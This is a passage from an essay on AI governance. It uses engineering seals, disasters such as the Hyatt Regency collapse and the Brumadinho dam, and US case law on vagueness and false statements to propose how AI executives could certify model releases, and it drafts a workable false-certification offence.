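Competent auditors are also scarce. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) objects that the new Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Accountants know how to test controls and resist a client's pressure, but few can tell whether a hacking evaluation was any good. AI researchers can judge the evaluation but lack the accountants' training, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. Strict independence rules would leave even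 fewer people eligible.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lead auditor has no direct stake in the company, but recent employees can take on narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests. Trained academics could add to the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms under public supervision because they think governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, so a legislature might reasonably reserve the most dangerous subjects for them.

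Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions and AIUC, which sell certification, helped write the paper. They also have an interest here, since several of these organizations would probably get more work if governments followed its advice. That gives readers more reason to discount the paper's optimism about how soon auditors could be ready (early to mid-2026 for AAL-2) than its account of what an auditor needs to see.

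## How engineers sign for what they cannot be certain of

Hardly anyone in AI can both judge a technical safety claim and take personal legal responsibility for it. Engineering has had such people since 1907, when Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers. A licensed professional engineer signs and seals the plans for a bridge or hotel before anyone builds it, even though the engineer cannot be certain it will stand.

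### What a seal asserts

Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning they directed the work and had the final say on its technical decisions. In Missouri, an engineer who seals plans they neither prepared nor personally supervised commits a misdemeanor. The people supervised do not always have to be the engineer's employees. North Carolina required them to be until it widened its rule in May 2024 (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*).

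The engineer also vouches that the work meets the standard of care, which is the skill and care that competent engineers would ordinarily use in the same circumstances. This is not a guarantee. The Arizona Legislature's *32-151. Certify; certification* defines an engineer's use of the word "certify" as "an expression of professional opinion regarding facts or findings" and not a warranty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5* has nearly the same definition. Whether a bridge's engineer met the standard of care therefore depends on the skill and care used in the work, not on whether the bridge stands.

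Engineers' associations defend this limit. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2019) points out that engineers' liability insurance excludes claims based on warranties, and that a warranty can make engineers pay for things outside their control. In *Position Statement No. 10-1750*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) opposes any law that would require guarantees. Both groups represent the people who would have to pay, but they have a point about insurance, because victims may collect very little from an uninsured engineer. Great American Insurance Group advises engineers to base a certificate on what they were hired to do, what they saw on site and what others told them, and to avoid phrases such as "free from defect".

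An engineer who gives only an opinion can still take on a lot of responsibility. According to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson, an Alabama engineer who seals a document accepts responsibility for its compliance with the profession's rules of conduct. In Missouri, an engineer who seals one document is responsible for the whole engineering project unless they attach a sealed statement listing the documents they vouch for and disclaiming responsibility for the rest.

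### How a safety factor works

Engineers rarely know exactly how much weight a structure will carry or how strong its materials are. They allow for this with a margin called a safety factor:

safety factor = capacity ÷ load

Suppose a walkway is expected to put at most 10 tons on a steel connection that would fail at 20 tons. The safety factor is 2. If the load is 20% heavier than expected and the steel is 15% weaker, the load is 12 tons and the capacity is 17 tons. The factor drops to about 1.4, but the walkway stays up because it falls only when the factor goes below 1.

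Building codes require larger margins where engineers are less certain. A common American rule multiplies a structure's own weight, which is easy to calculate, by 1.2, and the weight of people and furniture, which is harder to predict, by 1.6. The rule also counts only part of the material's nominal strength, such as 75% for some kinds of connection failure. If 4 of the 10 tons are the walkway itself and 6 are people, the connection must withstand 4 × 1.2 + 6 × 1.6 = 14.4 tons. Its 20 tons of strength count as 15, so it passes.

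Another engineer can redo this calculation and should get the same answer. The code, not the engineer who seals the design, sets how much danger the public should accept. Committees chose its figures after decades of tests and failures, and a city or state then made them law.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways that hung from the lobby ceiling of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been completed about a year earlier. The appeal court's opinion, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), describes how the engineers had signed for the walkways.

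In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one, so that each walkway hung directly from the rods. The company making the steel parts proposed two shorter sets of rods instead, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections at the fourth floor. In the invented example above, the same change would cut the safety factor from 2 to 1.

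The project engineer, Daniel Duncan, told a technician that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The court inferred that he never did the calculations needed to check it. The original connections had not met the city's building code either. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, put his seal on the drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure somebody else had.

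The firm had a later chance to find the mistake. Part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the engineers to check the whole design. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm then reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, although it had checked only the steel in the roof. This was a false statement about a process, so an investigator could disprove it by finding out what the firm had checked, without deciding how strong the walkways were.

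Missouri's licensing board revoked the licenses of both men and the firm in January 1986, after a 27-day hearing. The appeal court upheld the decision two years later. The Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing has a record of a case against Gillum, who was also licensed there.

Several of the court's answers to the engineers bear on AI:

- Gillum objected to losing his license over Duncan's mistakes. The court held that an engineer cannot delegate the responsibility that comes with a seal.
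- Both men said that steel fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court held that custom was no defense, because the licensing law made the engineer responsible.
- The board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen, because the offense was neglecting their duty.

The board had to show gross negligence, which the hearing commission defined as "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". It did not have to prove that either engineer knew the walkways were unsafe. The engineers called the term unconstitutionally vague, but the court accepted it, partly because licensing exists to protect the public rather than to punish. A criminal law against false opinions would therefore need more precise wording.

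### Merrimack Valley and the work nobody had to seal

Many American engineers never seal anything, because state laws exempt their employers. Missouri's law, for example, exempted people who did engineering for a manufacturer's own products. According to NSPE, 53 states and territories allow exemptions of some kind.

A disaster in Massachusetts drew attention to the exemption for public utilities. On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley and caused a series of fires and explosions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) that they damaged 131 structures. One person died, and at least 21 went to the hospital.

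ENR's *NTSB Issues Urgent Recommendations After Mass Pipeline Explosions* describes a simple cause. Workers for the utility, Columbia Gas, disconnected an old pipe that still had pressure sensors attached. When the pressure in that pipe dropped, the regulators opened to raise it and let far too much gas into the pipes still in use.

The investigators urged Massachusetts to end its exemption and require an engineer's seal on such plans, and the state did so. The NTSB later asked 31 other states to make the same change. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, complained in ENR's *Mass. Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report, Call for Reforms* that every state licenses people who cut hair, while 31 let people without even an engineering degree design gas systems. NSPE counts only 16 states with exemptions for utilities, so the number evidently depends on what is being counted.

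A seal might not have prevented the explosions, because the reviewing engineer would still have needed to know about the sensors on the old pipe. The NTSB also listed poor project documentation and risk assessment among the safety issues. NSPE, which has campaigned against exemptions for years, concedes that licensing can't prevent every accident. But under the new rule, before work starts, a named person has to ask what it could disturb. No outside body gives anyone at an AI developer that duty, even for work that could affect far more people than a gas main could.

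### Brumadinho

Engineers calculated a low safety factor for a dam at Brumadinho, in southeastern Brazil, where the mining company Vale stored mining waste. Engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared the dam stable. Months later, on January 25, 2019, it collapsed and killed 270 people, or 272 in accounts that include two unborn children.

TÜV SÜD had given Vale a 126-page audit in August 2018. According to Emerman's (2019) *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam*, the auditors calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which waterlogged waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. They concluded that the dam was stable because the factor was above 1.05. Emerman, a consultant, points to Canadian guidelines that recommend at least 1.5, and engineers reportedly expected at least 1.3 in this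 case.

| Safety factor | What it represents | Loss of strength that would bring the dam to the point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | The auditors' cut-off | 5% |
| 1.09 | The auditors' result | 8% |
| 1.3 | The reported expected minimum | 23% |
| 1.5 | The Canadian guideline | 33% |

The cut-off of 1.05 allowed only for error in the method of calculation. The strength of the waste was a much bigger uncertainty, and the auditors used average values for it. The chair of an expert panel on the collapse told Claims Journal (2019) that iron had bonded the waste together and made it potentially very brittle. He compared this to rust on a bridge but added that the materials in such a dam are hard to sample. A developer can make a similar mistake by reporting a narrow statistical margin on a test score when the larger doubt is whether the testers brought out everything the model could do.

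The full audit listed missing and inconsistent water-pressure readings, useless data on the dam's movement, and drains that cows had damaged, but the declaration gave only the finding that the dam was stable. ECCHR, a human rights group that helped victims' families file a complaint in Germany, explains in its *Q&A* (2026) that Brazilian authorities generally stepped in only when a certifier reported a problem.

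The certifier also depended on Vale for work. ECCHR reports that, according to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale regularly took contracts away from certifiers whose results it disliked. The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. The case ended in March 2023 with Vale due to pay $55.9 million, according to NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases.

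TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. According to *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* (Costa, 2026), the company maintains that the declarations followed the law and technical standards and that the dam was stable when its engineers issued them. Either the rules allowed a safety factor of 1.09 and so had no useful minimum, or they did not allow it and anyone who compared the factor with the required minimum could have seen the problem before the collapse.

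No court has yet convicted anyone. State prosecutors charged 16 people in January 2020, mainly with intentional homicide, but the case had to start again in the federal courts in 2023. Hearings began in February 2026 and should last until May 2027. A judge may then send the case to a jury. According to Carneiro (2026), in *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused in June to end the case against four defendants. Three of them are TÜV SÜD engineers and the fourth worked for Vale. Nascimento (2026) reported on December 1 that engineers who had certified the dam would testify in Munich, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*. About 1,400 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD there for around €600 million, according to *Brumadinho case moves forward*, by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead.

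ECCHR reports that the Brazilian defendants have already lost their engineering licenses. If so, professional discipline has worked faster than the criminal courts. It often can, because a licensing board does not have to prove homicide to stop someone from signing for another dam.

### The attempt to license software engineers

Software is the closest field to AI that engineering licenses have covered, and the attempt to license it mostly failed. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. No exam in the subject existed, so the first applicants had to qualify through experience.

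The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, came out against licensing software engineers in 1999. It considered the idea premature because the field had no settled body of knowledge that an exam could test. It also feared a license would falsely assure the public that the holder's software was reliable. A structural engineer can learn in advance how steel behaves under load, but two expert programmers might disagree about which methods make software safe, or about how to show that those methods had worked.

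Other professional groups, including the computer society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), carried on and helped create a national exam. The council that runs American engineering exams offered it from 2013 and dropped it after the April 2019 sitting, by which time fewer than 100 people had taken it.

Hardly any software engineers needed the license, because employers didn't ask for it and the exemptions for companies' own products covered most of the work. So the low numbers don't prove that ACM was right about the body of knowledge, especially since the organizers did manage to write an exam. A legislature that created a license for AI evaluators today could expect similarly low numbers unless it also reserved some task for license holders, such as signing a safety certificate. But ACM's objection is probably stronger for AI than it was for software, because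 an exam on how to test frontier models could be out of date before the first candidates got their results.

### What an AI executive could borrow

The opinion form would carry over to AI fairly well. An AI officer could certify that, in their professional opinion, the listed tests support the company's finding about a capability, and name the evidence they relied on and its gaps. This is more honest than a guarantee and more informative than a bare statement that the company followed its procedures. The Missouri rule about disclaimers would suit AI too. The officer would be responsible for the whole release unless they expressly excluded something, so they would have to tell readers if they were not vouching for, say, the version that staff use internally.

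An opinion is useful only if outsiders can judge whether the signer took enough care. They can judge an engineer's care using textbooks, codes and other engineers' testimony. People who evaluate AI models have a few shared practices, such as rules for reporting tests, but no agreed account of what a competent evaluator would do before giving an opinion. Until one exists, a certificate should list the minimum steps the signer must take, so that a court or regulator can check the signer's conduct against them.

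AI has nothing like a safety factor yet. A developer could try to calculate one by dividing the score that would signal danger by the model's score. If the danger level is 60% and the model scores 40%, the result is 1.5, which resembles the Canadian figure for dams. But a large reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's score on simple questions more than fivefold, and a change like that would far exceed a margin of 1.5. Nobody knows how much a higher score increases the chance of a catastrophe, either. An AI system also faces attackers who search for its weakest point, whereas the load on a bridge is not deliberately aimed at the weakest connection.

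Margins can still help where a company controls more of the conditions. If the danger level is a score of 60%, for example, a rule could require stronger safeguards at 30%. The officer could then attest to an exact fact, that the safeguards were on when the score passed 30%. Choosing 30% would be a judgment, and a public body should make it, as with building codes.

Engineers can refuse to sign because they have licenses. An employer can dismiss an engineer who won't seal a plan, but it then has to find another licensed engineer, who would be risking their own career. An AI company can replace an unwilling officer with anyone who is willing. Even a license gives limited protection when the client can easily take its business elsewhere, as Brumadinho suggests. A certification law would therefore need to protect officers who refuse to sign. It could ban retaliation against them and require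 the company to report the refusal to the regulator, with the officer's reasons, before anyone else may sign. American public companies already have to disclose when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one.

### Whether the chief executive should sign

Under the engineers' rule, most chief executives could not sign an opinion about an AI model because they did not direct the tests and could not check them, but the head of evaluations or a chief scientist could sign. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 took a similar approach, naming the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, as the signer.

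A technical officer who signs alone is an easy person to blame, though. The chief executive sets the launch date, the testing budget and the officer's pay, and could use all three to put pressure on the officer without signing anything. It can also be hard to hold a company's top executives responsible after a disaster. A Brazilian court dismissed the criminal case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in March 2024 because it saw no evidence that he was involved in the collapse. A higher court reopened the case in April 2026, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). He may well be innocent, but seven years after the collapse the courts were still deciding whether he should stand trial. A certificate signed by him would have recorded what he was responsible for finding out, though it would not have settled whether he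 was guilty.

If only the chief executive signs, they may rely on a summary they don't understand. They could later say that the subject was not their field, as Jeffrey Skilling did about Enron's accounts.

The technical officer and the chief executive should therefore both sign, the officer for the evidence and the chief executive for the conditions in which the officer judged it. Following the engineers' rule, the technical officer would also confirm that they had directed the work or checked it in enough depth to explain it. The chief executive should confirm specifically that the officer had the staff, time and access they asked for, that nobody had pressed them to change their conclusion, and that the company had told them everything it knew that might affect that conclusion. The chief executive would also have to state whether anyone had previously refused to sign for the same model.

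Requiring two signatures could let each signer shift responsibility to the other, as sub-certification can. After the Hyatt collapse, Missouri revoked both engineers' licenses, Duncan's for the work and Gillum's for his own failures as well as Duncan's. An AI law could likewise bar the chief executive from using the technical officer's signature as a defense if the executive knew of a reason to doubt it or chose someone unqualified to give it.

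## Writing a false-certification offence that is clear enough to enforce

An officer's certification is credible only if a court will punish a false one. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Even when the law is clear, the prosecutor must prove that the signed statement was false, which is difficult if the statement has several reasonable readings. A law against falsely certifying that a model's risk is "acceptable" might survive a vagueness challenge but would rarely lead to a conviction, whereas a law against lying about facts tied to specific dates could survive the challenge and lead to convictions.

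### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The classic American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). An Oklahoma law required state contractors to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Each day's violation could bring a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in jail. The state's labor commissioner told a bridge builder that the current rate near the town of Cleveland was $3.60, although the commissioner's own survey had found rates from $3.00 to $4.05. The builder paid its 25 laborers between $3.20 and $6.50.

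The Court could not tell which of these figures was the current rate, or where the locality ended, and it ruled against the law. It held that a criminal law denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". An AI certificate could easily repeat Oklahoma's mistake by referring to "current best practice in safety testing", because developers test in different ways and nobody has settled which way is best practice.

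The Court also explained that a law can be clear enough if it uses terms with a technical meaning that the people it covers know well, or terms with a settled meaning in case law, even if people may disagree about matters of degree.

The vagueness doctrine requires fair notice and also guards against arbitrary enforcement. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court warned that a vague law leaves police officers, judges and juries to set policy case by case. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people stopped by police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what was credible. Under a vague false-certification offence, a prosecutor could charge the head of an unpopular AI developer and ignore a favored rival who had signed the same words on similar evidence.

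Courts sometimes narrow a vague law instead of striking it down. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, challenged a fraud law that protected "the intangible right of honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited that law to bribes and kickbacks, which prosecutors had not accused him of taking. A court could narrow an AI offence too, but the narrower offence might not cover the conduct that worried the legislature.

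*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most relevant warning for anyone drafting a law about risk. A federal law lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that was serious enough. The Court found this hopelessly uncertain, but said it did not doubt the validity of laws under which a jury applies a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

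Judging a model's overall risk is more like what the judges in *Johnson* had to do. Someone has to imagine how millions of people will use the model, estimate the danger and decide how much danger is too much.

### Why business laws get more latitude

Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates business. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to buy a $150 license before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers alongside magazines such as *High Times*, sued before the village had enforced the rule, but it lost.

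The Court was tolerant because economic rules often cover a narrow subject and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act. They may also be able to ask officials what it means. Flipside's owner had done so, and the village attorney had advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". Frontier developers are much better placed than a small shop to get legal advice. A certification law could strengthen this argument by letting them request a binding interpretation and giving the regulator, say, 30 days to answer.

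Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that courts following *Hoffman Estates* tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws, and in laws that threaten constitutional rights, than in civil and economic ones. Flipside risked a fine of up to $500 a day, whereas a false-certification offence could mean years in prison. Developers might also argue that making them publish opinions about risk burdens their freedom of speech, though a duty to report facts would be easier to defend.

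Courts also tolerate more vagueness in a law that requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. The requirement mainly helps with fair notice, because a law that punishes only people who know their statement is false is unlikely to trap the innocent. But it cannot supply a meaning that the law lacks. Although an officer can know that staff skipped a test, they cannot know that a model poses an unacceptable risk if nobody has defined "unacceptable".

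A drafter also cannot rely on one obvious case to save a vague law. In *Hoffman Estates*, the challenger had to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications, but the Court in *Johnson* later rejected the idea that a vague law is valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct.

### The challenge to section 906

Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first defendant to test the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's criminal certification provision. Prosecutors accused him of helping to inflate the company's stock, and three counts alleged that he had falsely certified its reports. He argued that "fairly presents", "in all material respects" and "willfully certifies" were too vague for a criminal law. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected that argument in November 2004 in *United States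 of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*.

Bowdre relied partly on earlier uses of the words. The Supreme Court had already explained "material" in securities cases, and accountants and auditors had long used "fairly presents". Congress had put similar phrases into laws on pension plans and investment companies. She accepted that such terms mostly lack "quantitative certainty", but she did not think a criminal law needed it.

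Bowdre also relied on the state of mind that prosecutors had to prove. Under the 20-year tier of section 906, they had to show that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew that the law forbade certifying it, and intended to break the law. She compared this to a tax offence, in force since 1954, of willfully signing a return one does not believe to be true.

Accounting standards therefore mattered only indirectly. In a footnote, Bowdre quoted an auditing standard that ties fair presentation to generally accepted accounting principles. She used it as evidence that the business world already understood the phrase, and did not hold that section 906 would have been void without it. Another court could uphold an AI offence mainly because the offence required knowledge. But there would be much less history behind the AI offence, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

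The clear offence still did not produce a conviction. Alabama Public Radio's *Judge Drops More Charges Against Scrushy* (2005) reported that Bowdre threw out the second of the three certification counts during the trial. In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of all the remaining charges, although former HealthSouth finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. His lawyers had argued that these subordinates deceived him. If a jury can doubt what a chief executive knew about invented profits, it could easily doubt what an AI company's chief executive knew about a disputed hacking evaluation.

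### True statements that mislead

A certificate can also mislead its readers when every sentence in it is true. The film producer Samuel Bronston gave a true but misleading answer at a bankruptcy hearing, when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, but he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. The Court held that it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again.

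No one can ask an officer follow-up questions as they fill in a certificate, so the form has to include those questions. "List every test on which the model reached the danger threshold" leaves much less room for a true but misleading answer like Bronston's than "Describe your testing" does.

The same problem arose in *Thompson v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2025. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, a company collecting debts for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation billed him for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of his first loan. A jury convicted him under a law against making "any false statement" to influence the agency.

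The Court unanimously held that this law does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example from the argument was a surgeon who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times but doesn't mention that all but one of the patients died. The justices left the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false.

Context can make a partial answer false, though. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a child who eats all 12 cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, replies, "I ate three." Likewise, a certificate stating that GPT-5.3-Codex failed Irregular's simulated attacks would be true if the form asked only about that test, but probably false if it asked for every relevant result.

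A criminal law would do better to list the facts that the officer may not leave out than to ban misleading statements in general. Many federal laws do ban misleading statements, and the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its report on a new model. That standard seems reasonable for a civil fine, but it is risky as a basis for prison because almost any summary of a long technical report could give somebody a false impression.

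### Rules with more than one reading

Wilmington Trust, a bank in Delaware, had made many construction loans that came due during the financial crisis. If a borrower kept paying interest and the bank was arranging an extension, the bank did not count the loan as "past due". It reported $8.5 million of past-due loans at the end of 2009. Including the loans it had left out would have brought the total to $296.6 million.

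A jury convicted four executives of making false statements, and also convicted one of them, David Gibson, of false certification under section 906. A federal appeals court reversed those convictions in 2021 (*United States of America v. Robert V.A. Harra, Jr*, FindLaw). The SEC had asked the bank to report loans that were "contractually past due" without defining the term, and the bank's contracts let it extend a loan repeatedly without telling the borrower. Another federal regulator had posted guidance online that treated informally extended loans as not past due.

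The court held that when a reporting rule is ambiguous, prosecutors must prove either that their reading is the only reasonable one or that the statement was false under every reasonable reading. They could prove neither. A jury normally decides what is reasonable, and experts can testify about how people in the field use a term.

Intending to lie is not enough for a conviction, because the statement must also be false. The court pointed to an earlier case in which a man tried to deceive a federal agent about who had given him money but accidentally told the truth. Because his statement was true, he had not committed the crime.

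The Wilmington Trust rule would make certificates of compliance with a safety framework hard to enforce. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if a jury found OpenAI's reading of its own framework reasonable, a certificate of compliance based on that reading would not have been false, whatever the signer thought. OpenAI would have a weaker claim to this protection than Wilmington Trust, because the court based its rule on the government's duty to give fair warning, and OpenAI wrote the ambiguous words itself. But a drafter should not rely on judges to make that distinction.

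If the officer must attach the company's earlier interpretations to the certificate, the law could hold the officer to them, unless the regulator had already rejected them in writing. The regulator should also check its own website and those of other agencies for stray guidance, since such guidance helped defeat the Wilmington Trust case.

### When an opinion is false

A different difficulty arises when an officer certifies a professional opinion, as an engineer does. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

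In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. For example, "We believe the model is safe because it failed all eight tests for dangerous capabilities" is false if the model passed one of them.

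The Court also held that an opinion can mislead by omitting facts about its basis. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has looked into the question. If it never asked a lawyer, its statement may mislead readers. An AI officer who says "we believe the risk is low" without having read the test results could mislead them in much the same way.

But *Omnicare* was a civil case under a securities law that expressly covers misleading omissions. After *Thompson*, a criminal law that mentions only false statements probably would not cover the officer who never read the results. That is another reason to copy SB 1047's requirement that officers list what they reviewed before signing. Each item on the list is a statement of fact that a prosecutor can prove false if the officer did not review it.

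### A crime built on "acceptable levels"

The FRONTIER Act's central phrase, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is a good test case for a false-certification offence. The bill attaches only civil penalties to the duties based on it. Suppose Congress also made it a crime, punishable by ten years in prison, to certify that a model had reached those levels, knowing that it had not.

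The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is fairly precise about the scale of harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident involving the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. CounselStack's text of California's SB 53 has the same figures. Both also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but neither gives a probability at which it becomes material.

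The bigger problem is deciding whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which depends on how likely and how large each of them is. Here is an invented example. A company expects its model to bring $40 billion in benefits. The worst plausible misuse would kill a million people, and the company values each life at $10 million, for a total loss of $10 trillion. The benefits and the risk balance when

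p × $10 trillion = $40 billion

p = 0.4%

The chief executive thinks the chance of this disaster is 0.1%. That makes the expected loss $10 billion, so the certificate is true. The prosecutor's expert thinks the chance is 1%, which makes the expected loss $100 billion and the certificate false. No record of past catastrophes could show who is right. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count or whether to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so two people who agreed on the probability could still disagree about whether the certificate is true.

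A court might uphold this offence. It regulates sophisticated businesses, requires knowledge and covers at least one clear case, an executive who privately believes that the model will do more harm than good. But a developer's lawyers would have a serious argument that the offence is too vague, because the phrase has no history in the courts or in auditing and applying it involves the kind of speculation that troubled the Court in *Johnson*.

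Even if the law survived, prosecutors could seldom use it. Under the reasoning in *Harra*, they would have to show that the benefits did not outweigh the risk under any reasonable way of weighing them. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, the certificate is largely an opinion, so they would have to prove that the executive did not believe it. Their best evidence would be candid emails, and executives would soon stop writing them. That would harm safety, because companies need their staff to put doubts in writing.

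Keeping the penalty civil would reduce these problems but not remove them. Even in civil cases, federal agencies must make their interpretation of a rule clear before they can punish a company under it, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

### Redrafting the offence

A better offence would punish lies about things that had already happened when the officer signed. It might read like this invented example:

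> An officer commits an offence by signing a release certificate that contains any of these statements, knowing the statement is false: (1) by the date of the release decision, the company had run every test on the official schedule on the version of the model named here; (2) this certificate gives the result of each of those tests; (3) on that date, every safeguard named here was active on every platform named here; (4) this certificate lists every reportable fact known to the officer. A reportable fact is a result above a threshold on the schedule, a test that the company started but did not finish, or a written objection to the release from an employee with safety duties. An officer does not commit this offence merely because the model later causes harm.

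The fourth statement deals with the problem in *Thompson*. If an officer hides a known bad result, the list is incomplete, so the officer has signed a false statement rather than a merely misleading one.

Suppose the schedule has eight tests. On Monday the head of evaluations emails the chief executive to say that the seventh has not started. On Wednesday the chief executive certifies that the company has run all eight. The prosecutor can prove the case with the schedule, the test logs and the email, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

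Other cases are a more demanding test of the draft.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The officer reports every test but leaves out an objection that they read and remember | A crime, because statement 4 is false |
| Staff skip a test and the officer never asks | Usually no crime, because the officer does not know |
| The officer discloses everything and a customer later uses the model in an attack | No crime |
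| The company completes 34 of a test's 40 challenges and certifies that it ran the test | Unclear |
| An engineer writes "I'm nervous about this one" in a chat with the officer | Unclear |

OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one benchmark, and disclosed this. If an officer certified without comment that the company had "run" such a test, a jury might accept that the word means either all the challenges or only some of them, so the prosecution could fail under *Harra*. The schedule should define a completed run by the challenges attempted, the number of tries and the tools the model had.

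The engineer's chat message is a harder case. The law could make the duty precise by counting only objections filed through an official channel. But staff who feared for their jobs might never use it, and the officer could then leave out a warning that everybody in the office had heard. Requiring the company to accept anonymous objections would help somewhat.

The draft also gives officers a reason not to ask questions. Federal courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but that rule would not cover an officer who failed to ask only because they were busy. The law should therefore require officers to get dated written answers from the heads of evaluations and security before signing, and impose a civil fine on those who don't.

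Finally, an officer who truthfully disclosed that a model was extremely dangerous and then released it would commit no offence under this draft. A separate rule would have to give someone the power to stop the release.

### Whether criminal law already tolerates open standards

People already go to prison under standards no more exact than "acceptable risk". Many American states follow the Model Penal Code in defining recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". To decide whether a risk was unjustifiable, a jury has to weigh it against what the defendant hoped to gain, which is roughly the comparison in the FRONTIER Act. Antitrust law makes unreasonable restraints of trade a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld that standard in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in that case that people's fates often depend on correctly guessing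 how a jury will judge a matter of degree.

This argument shows that an open standard is not automatically void, but it does less to show that one would work for a safety certificate. Jurors deciding whether a driver was reckless know what driving is like, and they usually have a specific act and injury to consider. A false-certification offence applies even if the model never hurts anyone, so jurors would have to judge a forecast about a technology few of them understand. Antitrust practice also suggests some caution. Federal prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for conduct such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, which courts treat as illegal without a wider inquiry, and leave harder questions of reasonableness to civil cases.

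Recklessness could still be a useful standard if a release kills people. A jury could judge whether an executive's decision to release the model was reckless, given what the executive knew. That would punish the executive for releasing the model, not for signing the certificate.

The certification law could also include a lesser offence for officers who sign a factual statement while aware of a substantial chance that it is untrue. An officer who hears that testing is "behind schedule" and signs without checking might not know that a test is missing, but has probably been reckless. The standard is workable here because the jury can start from a definite fact, which is whether the company ran the test.

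### The European legality principle

European countries would have to meet a similar requirement. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including the UK, forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to require that criminal laws be accessible and foreseeable, meaning that people can find the law and work out, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them liable.

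The European court also expects more of professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C without a pharmacist's license. He argued that the legal definition of a "medicinal product" was too vague. The court disagreed, partly because people running a business can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of what they do. French courts had also ruled on similar products by the time of his offence, but the first AI executive to face trial would have no such rulings to consult.

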